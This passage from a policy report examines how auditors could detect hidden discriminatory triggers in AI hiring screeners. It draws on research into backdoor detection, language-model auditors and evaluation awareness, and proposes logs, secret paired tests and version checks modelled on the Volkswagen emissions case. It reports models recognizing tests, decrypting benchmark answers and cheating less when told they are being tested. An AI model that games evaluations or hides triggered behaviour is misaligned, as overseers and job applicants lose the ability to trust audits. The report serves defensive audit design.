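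It also relies on the model revealing something about the trigger when generating text freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on its own model with a planted trigger. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated had anything to do with the hidden behavior.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes another method, which examines a model's weights without running the model. On two small language models, the method recovered part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary cases but in none of the 16 cases where an adversary had prepared for it. This is consistent with the proof, mentioned earlier, that no efficient test can find some planted triggers.

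These methods seem poorly suited to the career-break screener. They have no fixed phrase to recover, because one résumé might mention three years at home with children while another might just have a gap between two dates. The rule also depends on the applicant's sex. All three methods also need the model's weights, the highest level of access, which many vendors can't provide.

A trigger may be easier to notice when it takes effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites detectors that scored above 0.99 out of 1 at recognizing, from a model's internals, when it is about to carry out a planted behavior. An auditor with access to the model's weights could in principle run such a detector over last year's applications without knowing the trigger. But these results come from models that researchers built for the purpose, and a screener that had learned to mark women down might show no comparable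 internal sign.

Goyal and colleagues found a related limit when they trained detectors to catch lies by four language models. Access to one internal layer was important, but access to more layers added little. When the lies were of kinds missing from the detectors' training, more access didn't always help, though making the detector larger did. A hiring auditor looking for an unknown rule would be in a similar position.

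### Models with a fixed list of inputs

Medical prediction models resemble hiring tools more than general assistants do, because they turn facts about a person into a score. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, using 25 facts such as age, blood pressure and symptoms. They then made 24 flawed copies. Some underestimated the risk for a subgroup, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others made predictions that jumped implausibly at a certain value.

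The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It had no patient records and couldn't see inside the models, so it invented patients and studied the predictions. Its instructions asked for a list of problems but didn't mention that anyone had planted flaws. It audited each model three times, taking a median of 16 minutes per audit, and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three failures were on the same model.

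This is the most encouraging result for hiring. Each flawed subgroup was defined by two or three facts, such as being over 75 and having a certain symptom, and the career-break rule also combines two facts. But the subgroups made up 6% to 13% of patients, while the career-break rule applies to about 0.5% of applicants. An auditor who invents test cases can try rare combinations as easily as common ones, but the study doesn't show that this auditor would have thought to try the rare ones.

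It also reported far too many problems. Each audit produced about 11 reports that a program could check, and 60% of them failed the check that Liu and Yang had specified in advance. Most of the reports that failed described real but small irregularities. About 15% of all the checkable reports, or one or two per audit, described something that wasn't in the model at all. In hiring, paired tests could weed these out.

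Liu and Yang also tried a simpler approach, an ordinary program that searched for these three types of flaw. It did slightly better than the AI investigator, finding all 24. The comparison isn't quite fair because they knew what kinds of flaw to expect, but it suggests that an auditor with a good list of things to check may not need an AI investigator.

Narrower triggers are harder to find. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) describes a similar test in which a language model could submit at most 150 requests to each network. The model detected all five broader flaws but only one of three narrow triggers, and it described that trigger as 4.5 times wider than it was. Outside their triggers, the three networks with narrow triggers made errors on only about one request in 1,000. The broader flaws caused errors on 3% to 19% of the same requests, so a few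 dozen ordinary requests would usually reveal them.

### Models that recognize a test

A tool could also evade an audit by behaving well only during tests. The language models that vendors build on are getting better at recognizing tests. In each of the three commercial families that Li and colleagues tested, the newest model was best at telling tests from real use. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no ability to do this to nearly matching American ones within months. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined, which have public weights and include two versions of Qwen, have different internal representations for test prompts and ordinary prompts.

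*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) shows that recognizing a test and behaving differently in it are separate abilities that can diverge substantially. Some models do act on that recognition. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognized that it was taking a web-search test and decrypted the answers.

A model's belief about a test's purpose may affect its behavior more than knowing it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled safety-related decisions in tests and in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose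 changed the rate in the opposite direction.

A quick experiment by the blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, is consistent with this. On one task that invites cheating, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, the rate dropped to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the results very tentative, and they cover only one task. If they hold up, an auditor can't assume that a vendor's next model will react to tests as its last one did.

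Developers' own reports don't establish how large the effect is. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic published little about how the model's behavior changed, or even in which direction.

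None of these studies involved hiring tools. A screener that quickly scores one résumé at a time may have little chance to recognize a test. The vendor could also program the tool to behave differently during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars, even if the model can't recognize them. If recognition does affect screeners, the studies suggest being careful about how obvious a test's purpose is. A prompt with two résumés that differ only in name looks very much like a bias test. Submitting them separately, among ordinary applications, would make the test less obvious. Hsu and Arnesen's results also suggest that the error could run in either direction, so an audit with invented applicants might make a tool look worse than it is in real use.

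### When a developer examines its own model

Anthropic has complete access to its models and far more resources than a hiring auditor, yet it still can't rule out hidden conditional behavior. Its *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether its models might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals Anthropic didn't intend. The report argues that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have escaped notice. For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it mainly claims that the expected harm is low. It acknowledges that such behavior may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects, and that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

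METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were not confident that the methods used to assess the risk would have detected a higher one.

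The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they didn't change any conclusions during that process.

Catastrophic risk is very different from hiring bias, but a hiring auditor who finds nothing should have the same doubt about the method. The auditor could address it by planting a known rule in a copy of the screener, as Liu and Yang did with their medical models, and checking whether the audit detects it. The audit that New York requires would miss the career-break rule if it were planted this way.

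### How much carries over to hiring

A hiring auditor has two advantages over the people who audited general assistants. The auditor already knows roughly what misbehavior looks like, because treating an equally qualified man and woman differently is suspicious whatever the reason. The auditor also has fewer things to try.

Suppose an auditor lists 200 facts that a résumé might contain, including a long career break. The auditor starts with two résumés that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, and the tool advances both. Adding each fact separately to each résumé takes 400 more applications, for a total of 402. If the tool rejects only the woman's résumé with the career break, the auditor has found the rule.

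The number of applications needed grows quickly if the rule depends on more facts, as it does in a search through past records. Trying every set of three facts on both résumés takes about 2.6 million applications. Résumés are also free text, so the same fact can be worded in countless ways, and no list of 200 facts is complete. Liu and Yang's medical models therefore resemble a hiring tool that scores a fixed form much more than one that reads résumés.

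Time and money may be smaller obstacles than they were for the human teams. The sandbagging exercise took 240 person-hours, or six weeks of full-time work for one person, which is a lot for an audit that produces a table of ratios. Liu and Yang's AI auditor needed about 15 minutes per model, though someone would still have to check its reports.

Lack of access is the more serious problem. Every auditor in these experiments could query the model or examine its weights, and New York's calculation requires neither. An auditor who could submit a few hundred applications would have a good chance of finding a simple rule that depended on one fact besides sex, even if the vendor had hidden the rule. This assumes that the fact was on the list and that the tool treated test applications like real ones. The experiments give much less reason for confidence about finding a rule that depended on several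 facts, or one that the tool suspended during tests.

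## Which rule changes would make detection possible

Regulators have dealt before with a product that met the rules only during tests. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests from signals such as speed, air pressure and the position of the steering wheel. The cars met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, during a test, but the software made the emissions controls less effective on the road.

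### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

US regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published sequence of speeds. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on the road. They tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

Both Volkswagens met the limit in the laboratory. The engineers then fitted portable measuring equipment to the cars and drove them on highways, city streets and hilly country roads in California. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on these routes, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW generally stayed at or below the limit except in the hills, so neither the equipment nor diesel engines in general could explain the Volkswagens' results.

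The team published its findings in May 2014 without knowing the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update, but California's regulator found that the updated cars still emitted too much. Regulators then refused to approve the next year's diesels until the company explained the gap. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted what the cars' software did. About 11 million cars worldwide ran that software.

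The US Environmental Protection Agency responded by telling manufacturers that it might test any car under ordinary driving conditions, but did not say which conditions it would choose. The European Union added a road test to its approval process, for new models from September 2017 and for nearly all new cars two years later. A driver takes the car through city, country and motorway traffic for 90 to 120 minutes with measuring equipment attached. At first, diesels could emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer in this test, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. The EU has since tightened the allowance.

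The road tests seem to have worked. In 2014 the ICCT analyzed road measurements from 15 modern diesels and found average emissions of about seven times the European limit. Roadside sensors have since recorded far lower emissions from diesels approved under the new rules than from earlier ones with the same laboratory limit. The enormous fines manufacturers faced probably contributed too. The rules cover only certain ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, so a car could still pollute more outside them.

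### Where cars and hiring tools differ

Volkswagen's software was much easier to detect than the career-break screener. It weakened the emissions controls in most ordinary driving, so almost any long trip would have exposed it, whereas the screener's rule affects one woman in a hundred. The test equipment also measured the harm directly, but a rejection looks the same whether or not it was fair, so an auditor needs a second application to compare it with.

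The engineers could also test the cars without Volkswagen's help, whereas testing most hiring tools requires an employer's account. Regulators could then cite a legal limit and withhold approval, but Local Law 144 has no pass mark or approval step.

Hiring audits could likewise compare test results with real use and avoid telling the tool's maker everything about the test in advance. They would also need several other changes.

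### Results for each job and employer

Pooling hid the 82 pymetrics positions that had adverse impact on Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact separately for each position. They acknowledge that this may contradict the example in the city's rule, which appears to merge records from several employers. DCWP wrote that example, so the agency could probably change it without a new law.

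Many jobs attract too few applicants for this to work. A sensible compromise would be to group an employer's jobs only if they use the same model, instructions and cutoff score. A regulator could also start with the jobs that attract the most applicants. In the pymetrics records, 23% of positions accounted for 80% of the adverse impact on applications from Black candidates.

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future audit laws. They want auditors to explain how they combined or filtered the data, and to measure disparities at every point in the range of scores rather than only at the median. They don't explicitly ask for results by job, and even with these changes, the career-break screener's effect on the averages would be too small to notice.

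### Logs and the choice of data

To find a content trigger in past decisions, an auditor needs to know what applicants submitted. A useful log would link each application to the tool's output, its instructions and settings at the time, and its exact version. Gerchick and colleagues want published audits to include part of this information, namely a version number and the period the data covers. The recommendation to require the full log is an inference from the failures described earlier, though the EU's AI Act will require automatic logging.

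Complete logs would also let an auditor rerun old applications through the current tool, several times each if its scores vary.

A log is less useful if the vendor decides which rows the auditor sees. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, recommends that audit laws set clear procedures for access to data and require documentation of the datasets that companies hand over. A rule stricter than that proposal would let the auditor or DCWP choose the period and the sample after the decisions had been made. Each month, the vendor could send DCWP a digital fingerprint of its log, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The auditor could then detect later edits, and could check for rows missing from the start by comparing the number of rows with the employer's own count of applicants.

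DCWP may already be able to demand some of these records. WilmerHale notes that the agency's commissioner has subpoena authority, but discusses it mainly in connection with consumer protection.

### Paired tests with some cases kept secret

Even good records can leave the cause of a gap unclear, and paired tests are the most direct way to find it. Gerchick and colleagues mention such tests as an idea for future laws but don't include them in their ten recommendations. The experiments with language models suggest the tests should use the employer's real instructions and company description, because a screener can look fair with a bare prompt and biased with a realistic one. An auditor should repeat at least some pairs for different jobs, descriptions and cutoffs.

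If DCWP published every test case, a vendor could adjust its tool to pass those cases and change nothing else. DCWP could instead publish the method and most of the cases, but keep the rest secret and replace them each year. This suggestion is inferred from the emissions precedent, and none of the hiring-audit proposals described here includes it. Some of the secret cases should be submitted through the employer's ordinary application page, where nothing marks them as tests.

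Economists have already run such tests on a large scale. In a study described by Bommasani and colleagues, Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, or about 770 per company. They found that employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. Critics of such studies object to the deception and question what the results measure. A law could reduce the legal risk by authorizing the tests, limiting their number and requiring testers to withdraw applications before recruiters spend much time on them.

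### Instructions, settings and the model

Some of a hiring tool's conditional rules would be obvious to anyone who could read its instructions and settings. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that lawmakers consider giving auditors broader access where feasible. One option is an interface that lets auditors run any test on the model, including tests of its internals, without letting them copy its weights.

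For hiring tools, it would make sense to require that auditors always receive the instructions, the settings and the ability to submit applications. They would get access to the model's internals only when something remains unexplained, such as the tool treating invented applications more leniently than similar real ones. This limit is an inference, but it fits Goyal and colleagues' finding that access to the internals helped little with measuring average gaps and much more with catching a dishonest developer.

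### Testing the version that applicants face

An auditor could examine a fair version of the screener while the employer used a different one. To rule this out, the vendor could compute a fingerprint of the audited model, instructions and settings, and the live system could record the same fingerprint with every decision. If the vendor rents another company's language model, it could record the developer's name for the model version and a fingerprint of its own instructions.

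A fingerprint can't reveal whether a single version recognizes tests and changes its behavior, and it is reliable only if the live system reports it accurately. An inspector could check the reporting by choosing some logged applications and asking the employer to run them again. DLA Piper reports that DCWP has agreed to use demonstrations "where appropriate", and having the inspector choose the applications would make a demonstration harder to stage.

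The audited version may not stay in use for long. Groves points out that a system can seem fair in a laboratory but discriminate once an organization uses it in a particular context, so auditors may need to test routinely or even continuously. A full audit after every small change would be excessive, but the vendor could run a fixed set of applications before and after each change and investigate any decisions that differ.

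If an update added the career-break rule, it would reverse an average of two or three decisions among 1,000 random applications, half of them from women, with about an 8% chance of reversing none. If the test set also included a few strong résumés from women with long career breaks, the change would be obvious every time. The test should run again when an employer edits the company description or the cutoff, even if the vendor hasn't changed anything.

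### Vendors and the tools that the law covers

Most of these changes require something only the vendor has. According to Groves, New York's law would originally have required vendors and developers to have their tools audited, but the duty later moved to employers. Dividing the duty between vendors and employers would be better. The vendor would keep the logs and version records, test the shared parts of the tool and give auditors access. The employer would report its instructions, its cutoffs and how it actually used the scores. This division is an inference, although the EU and Colorado already assign some similar duties to vendors.

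Gerchick and colleagues also want each published audit to include who reviewed the results, how the company decides whether to act on them, and the names and titles of people to contact. Currently, a vendor and an employer can each plausibly say a problem was the other's responsibility.

These changes help only if the law covers the tool. In a comment on the draft rule, *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the research institute Data & Society objected that the definition covered only tools that entirely or predominantly replace human judgment. Most commercial tools score and sort applicants before a person makes the final decision. Data & Society suspected that most people scored by algorithms would have no protection, and wanted the rule to cover any algorithmic scoring. It also argued that the federal sex and race categories should be "a floor, not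 a ceiling". Gerchick and colleagues similarly recommend adding characteristics such as disability, pregnancy and age.

### A public archive and access for researchers

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them on one page. Employers would also post their audits at a standard web address and keep the old ones online. The files would be machine-readable and include the tool's version and the date of first use. They also want employers to register a compliant audit before using a tool, which would give the agency some of the leverage that car regulators had over Volkswagen.

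An archive would make it much easier to notice that a tool's ratios had dropped after an update, or that one employer's results differed from other employers'. It wouldn't expose content triggers, because the published tables would still contain no applications.

Researchers could do more with access to the underlying records. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider requiring such access, citing the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires it of online platforms with at least 45 million EU users. They also recommend that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' datasets. The reports that employers already file with the EEOC are aggregated and anonymous, so nobody can use them to check whether the same person was rejected everywhere.

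Their remaining recommendation is that agencies monitor how many employers depend on the same algorithms. As of May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used HireVue. This monitoring would show an agency looking for triggers where one faulty model could affect applicants at many companies.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

Besides demonstrations, DCWP agreed after the state comptroller's review to improve how it routes complaints, train staff across its divisions and adopt written procedures. DLA Piper reports that the agency had not been using its own "Enforcement Workbook" when it reviewed audits. These changes alone would probably expose few triggers, because rejected applicants rarely know why the tool rejected them.

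Complaints would be more useful if each applicant learned the name and version of the tool, as Colorado's new law will allow. DCWP could then group complaints about the same version and look for something the applicants had in common. It would need to ask about details such as career breaks, since few people would think to mention them.

An employee who saw someone write a discriminatory rule could reveal it without any statistics. The New York City Council's package of AI bills includes payments for whistleblowers, though the bills concern AI in general, not hiring audits. Tomkowitz (2026), testifying for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, opposes these payments and the proposed right to sue, arguing that they could encourage speculative lawsuits. But Tomkowitz supports protecting employees and contractors who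 report legitimate safety concerns in good faith. Extending that protection to people who report hidden hiring rules should be less controversial than paying them.

Gerchick and colleagues also suggest "bias bounties", which would pay auditors for finding and disclosing bias, as software companies pay people for finding security flaws. Unlike a whistleblower payment, a bounty could reward someone who found an accidental trigger that no employee knew about.

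### A duty to act on what an audit finds

Groves blames part of Local Law 144's failure on a faulty "theory of change", because the law requires a company to publish its audit results but lets it keep using a biased tool. Groves wants real penalties for breaking audit laws, as do Gerchick and colleagues. Groves also wants a way for people to challenge an audit's result.

A duty to act shouldn't force an employer to abandon a tool whenever one ratio falls below 0.8, since small groups produce low ratios by chance. It could require the employer to investigate within a fixed period, stop using any rule that further tests confirm, and reconsider the applicants that rule affected. These details are inferred from the proposals.

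Such a duty might discourage employers from looking thoroughly. The law firm DLA Piper already suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers review their audits under legal privilege, which generally prevents an opponent in a lawsuit from obtaining the review. Regulators could reduce this problem by making the main tests compulsory and lowering the penalty for employers that promptly report and fix a trigger.

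### Which triggers the changes would catch

An asterisk marks a change that goes beyond the proposals described above, at least in part.

| Change | Segment trigger | Content trigger | Test-status trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Results for each job and employer** | Yes, with enough applicants | Only if it is concentrated in one job | No |
| **Logs of inputs, outputs and versions*** | Yes, with enough applicants | Yes, if enough applicants meet the condition and the auditor checks it | Only by comparison with tests |
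| **Data chosen by the auditor or regulator*** | Stops the vendor from leaving out a bad segment | Stops the vendor from leaving out bad rows | Stops the vendor from choosing a period of good behavior |
| **Paired tests, some of them secret*** | Yes, for the jobs and settings tried | Yes, for the conditions tried | Yes, if the secret applications look real |
| **Access to instructions, settings and sometimes the model** | Yes, if someone wrote the rule down | Yes, if someone wrote the rule down, and sometimes if the model learned it | Sometimes |
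| **Proof of the version in use*** | Only if the trigger is in a different version | Only if the trigger is in a different version | Yes, if the vendor swaps versions, but not if one version recognizes tests |
| **Re-testing and monitoring** | Yes, for changes that affect the cases tested | Yes, for changes that affect the cases tested | Only with data from real use |
| **Duties on vendors*** | Makes the other tests possible | Makes the other tests possible | Makes the other tests possible |
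| **Public archive** | Sometimes, if results change or stand out | No | No |
| **Researcher access** | Yes, with enough applicants | Yes, if the records include what applicants submitted | Only if researchers can also run tests |
| **Complaints and whistleblowers** | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes, if an insider knows |
| **Duty to act** | Corrects it after detection | Corrects it after detection | Corrects it after detection |

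Logs and paired tests contribute most to detection. Logs show how the tool treated real people, and paired tests can create applications that are rare or absent in the logs. If a tool behaved differently when tested, a vendor that wanted to hide this would have to make the test results consistent with the logs.

### The case against

The main objection is that such rules would be too burdensome. Tomkowitz argues that the city council's bill on outside validation, Introduction 2602, would amount to an approval system and burden harmless software along with risky tools. The Chamber would prefer risk assessments and documentation, limited to clearly defined high-risk uses. Hiring tools would easily qualify as high-risk, and the EU already classifies them that way. But documentation alone wouldn't expose a trigger that the vendor didn't know about.

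Tomkowitz also objects that several of the bills would require companies to meet standards that don't exist yet. The objection is fair for audits too, because nobody has settled how many paired tests are enough or which facts they should vary. Gerchick and colleagues admit that many of their own recommendations depend on agreement about unsolved problems. DCWP could run the new tests for a year without penalties and publish what it learned before making them compulsory.

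Small employers would struggle to pay for a custom audit and would have too few applicants to learn much from one. The vendor could test the shared tool once for all its clients, and a small employer that used the default settings could rely on the result. An employer that wrote its own instructions would need some extra tests, but most of these could be automated.

Controlled access can protect trade secrets, as it did in the 2021 pymetrics audit. Privacy is harder to protect because detailed logging requires vendors to keep résumés and demographic data for longer. Vendors could delete direct identifiers and limit how long they keep the rest.

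More tests also mean more false alarms, so an auditor should publish only what follow-up tests confirm. Bommasani and colleagues consider their uncorrected results potentially as relevant to enforcement as the corrected ones, since the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate.

Vendors might also stop sharing data voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their own findings could discourage companies from collecting demographic data. Compulsory access would at least remove secretive vendors' advantage over open ones. Some employers might still stop using hiring tools in New York, as one told Wright and colleagues it had. That wouldn't necessarily help applicants, because the people who replaced the tool could also be biased, and nobody would audit them.

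#### Keeping the simple statistic

Some of the law's critics think the impact ratio is worth keeping. Groves counts the creation of a standard test among the law's successes, and reports that, according to auditors, it led some companies to adopt broader responsible AI practices. One interviewee called the law the "first pancake", which usually comes out badly but improves the later ones.

The rules should keep the impact ratio, with separate results for each job, because it costs little to calculate, anyone can check the arithmetic, and it can reveal ordinary bias that affects a large share of a group. A long technical report would be harder to compare across employers and easier to fill with reassuring language. The rules should also require tests that look for rarer problems. The published summary should state which tests the auditor ran, so that readers don't mistake a good ratio for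 evidence that the tool has no triggers for rare misbehavior.

### A workable audit of the career-break screener

Suppose an employer received 10,000 applications last year, half from women, and used the same version of the screener throughout. About 1% of each sex had a career break of more than two years, so the rule affected about 50 women. The auditor doesn't know that the rule exists. The audit could go as follows:

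1. **Identify the tool.** The auditor records the version, instructions, settings and cutoff for each job, and checks that they match those in the logs.
2. **Calculate the ratios.** The auditor calculates impact ratios for each job. Women's ratio is about 0.99 overall, so nothing stands out.
3. **Rerun the real applications.** The auditor runs all 10,000 through the tool unchanged and compares the results with the original decisions. If the vendor had supplied a copy without the rule, about 25 women whom the live tool rejected would now advance.
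4. **Swap the applicants' sex.** The auditor runs the 10,000 applications again with the names and other signs of sex changed. About 25 women with long breaks advance as men, and about 25 men with long breaks fail as women.
5. **Add facts one at a time.** For each of five jobs, the auditor adds each of 200 facts separately to a man's and a woman's version of a strong résumé. At 402 applications per job, this takes 2,010 in total.
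6. **Repeat the suspicious pairs.** If the tool randomly rejects strong résumés 5% of the time, about 50 of the 1,000 comparisons will show only the woman failing. Submitting both versions five more times takes about 500 applications. The career-break pairs give the same result every time, while the accidental ones don't.
7. **Work out the rule.** The auditor takes 20 new résumés that the tool advances, in a man's and a woman's version, and gives each version breaks of 6, 12, 18, 25 and 36 months. These 200 applications show that women start to fail somewhere between 18 and 25 months.
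8. **Test the live tool in secret.** DCWP submits 20 pairs with a long break and 20 without one through the employer's ordinary application page, spread over several weeks. These 80 applications check whether the live tool behaves as it did in the audit.

The audit uses about 2,800 invented applications, only 80 of which reach the employer, and 20,000 reruns of real ones. Software could do most of this work. The expensive part would be writing realistic résumés and deciding whether a result makes sense.

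Random variation would make the results of step 4 harder to interpret. If each run had a 5% chance of giving the wrong answer, nearly one application in ten would get a different result by chance. But results would change for about half of the 100 applicants with long breaks, so the auditor could still find the pattern by checking what the applications with changed results had in common. The swap also has to cover clues other than names, such as attendance at a women's college.

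DCWP could test the auditor as well, by having the vendor secretly plant a known rule in a copy of the screener.

If the audit confirmed the rule, the employer would have to remove it, repeat the tests and reconsider the 50 women. About 25 of them would have advanced if they had been men.

The same audit could easily miss a rule that required three unusual facts together. Step 5 adds only one fact at a time. If the combination occurred in one application in 1,000, step 4 would produce only about five genuine reversals among hundreds of accidental ones. Trying every pair of facts on both versions of a résumé would take about 40,000 applications for each job, which is feasible for software. The auditor would need a good reason to suspect particular facts before testing sets of three.
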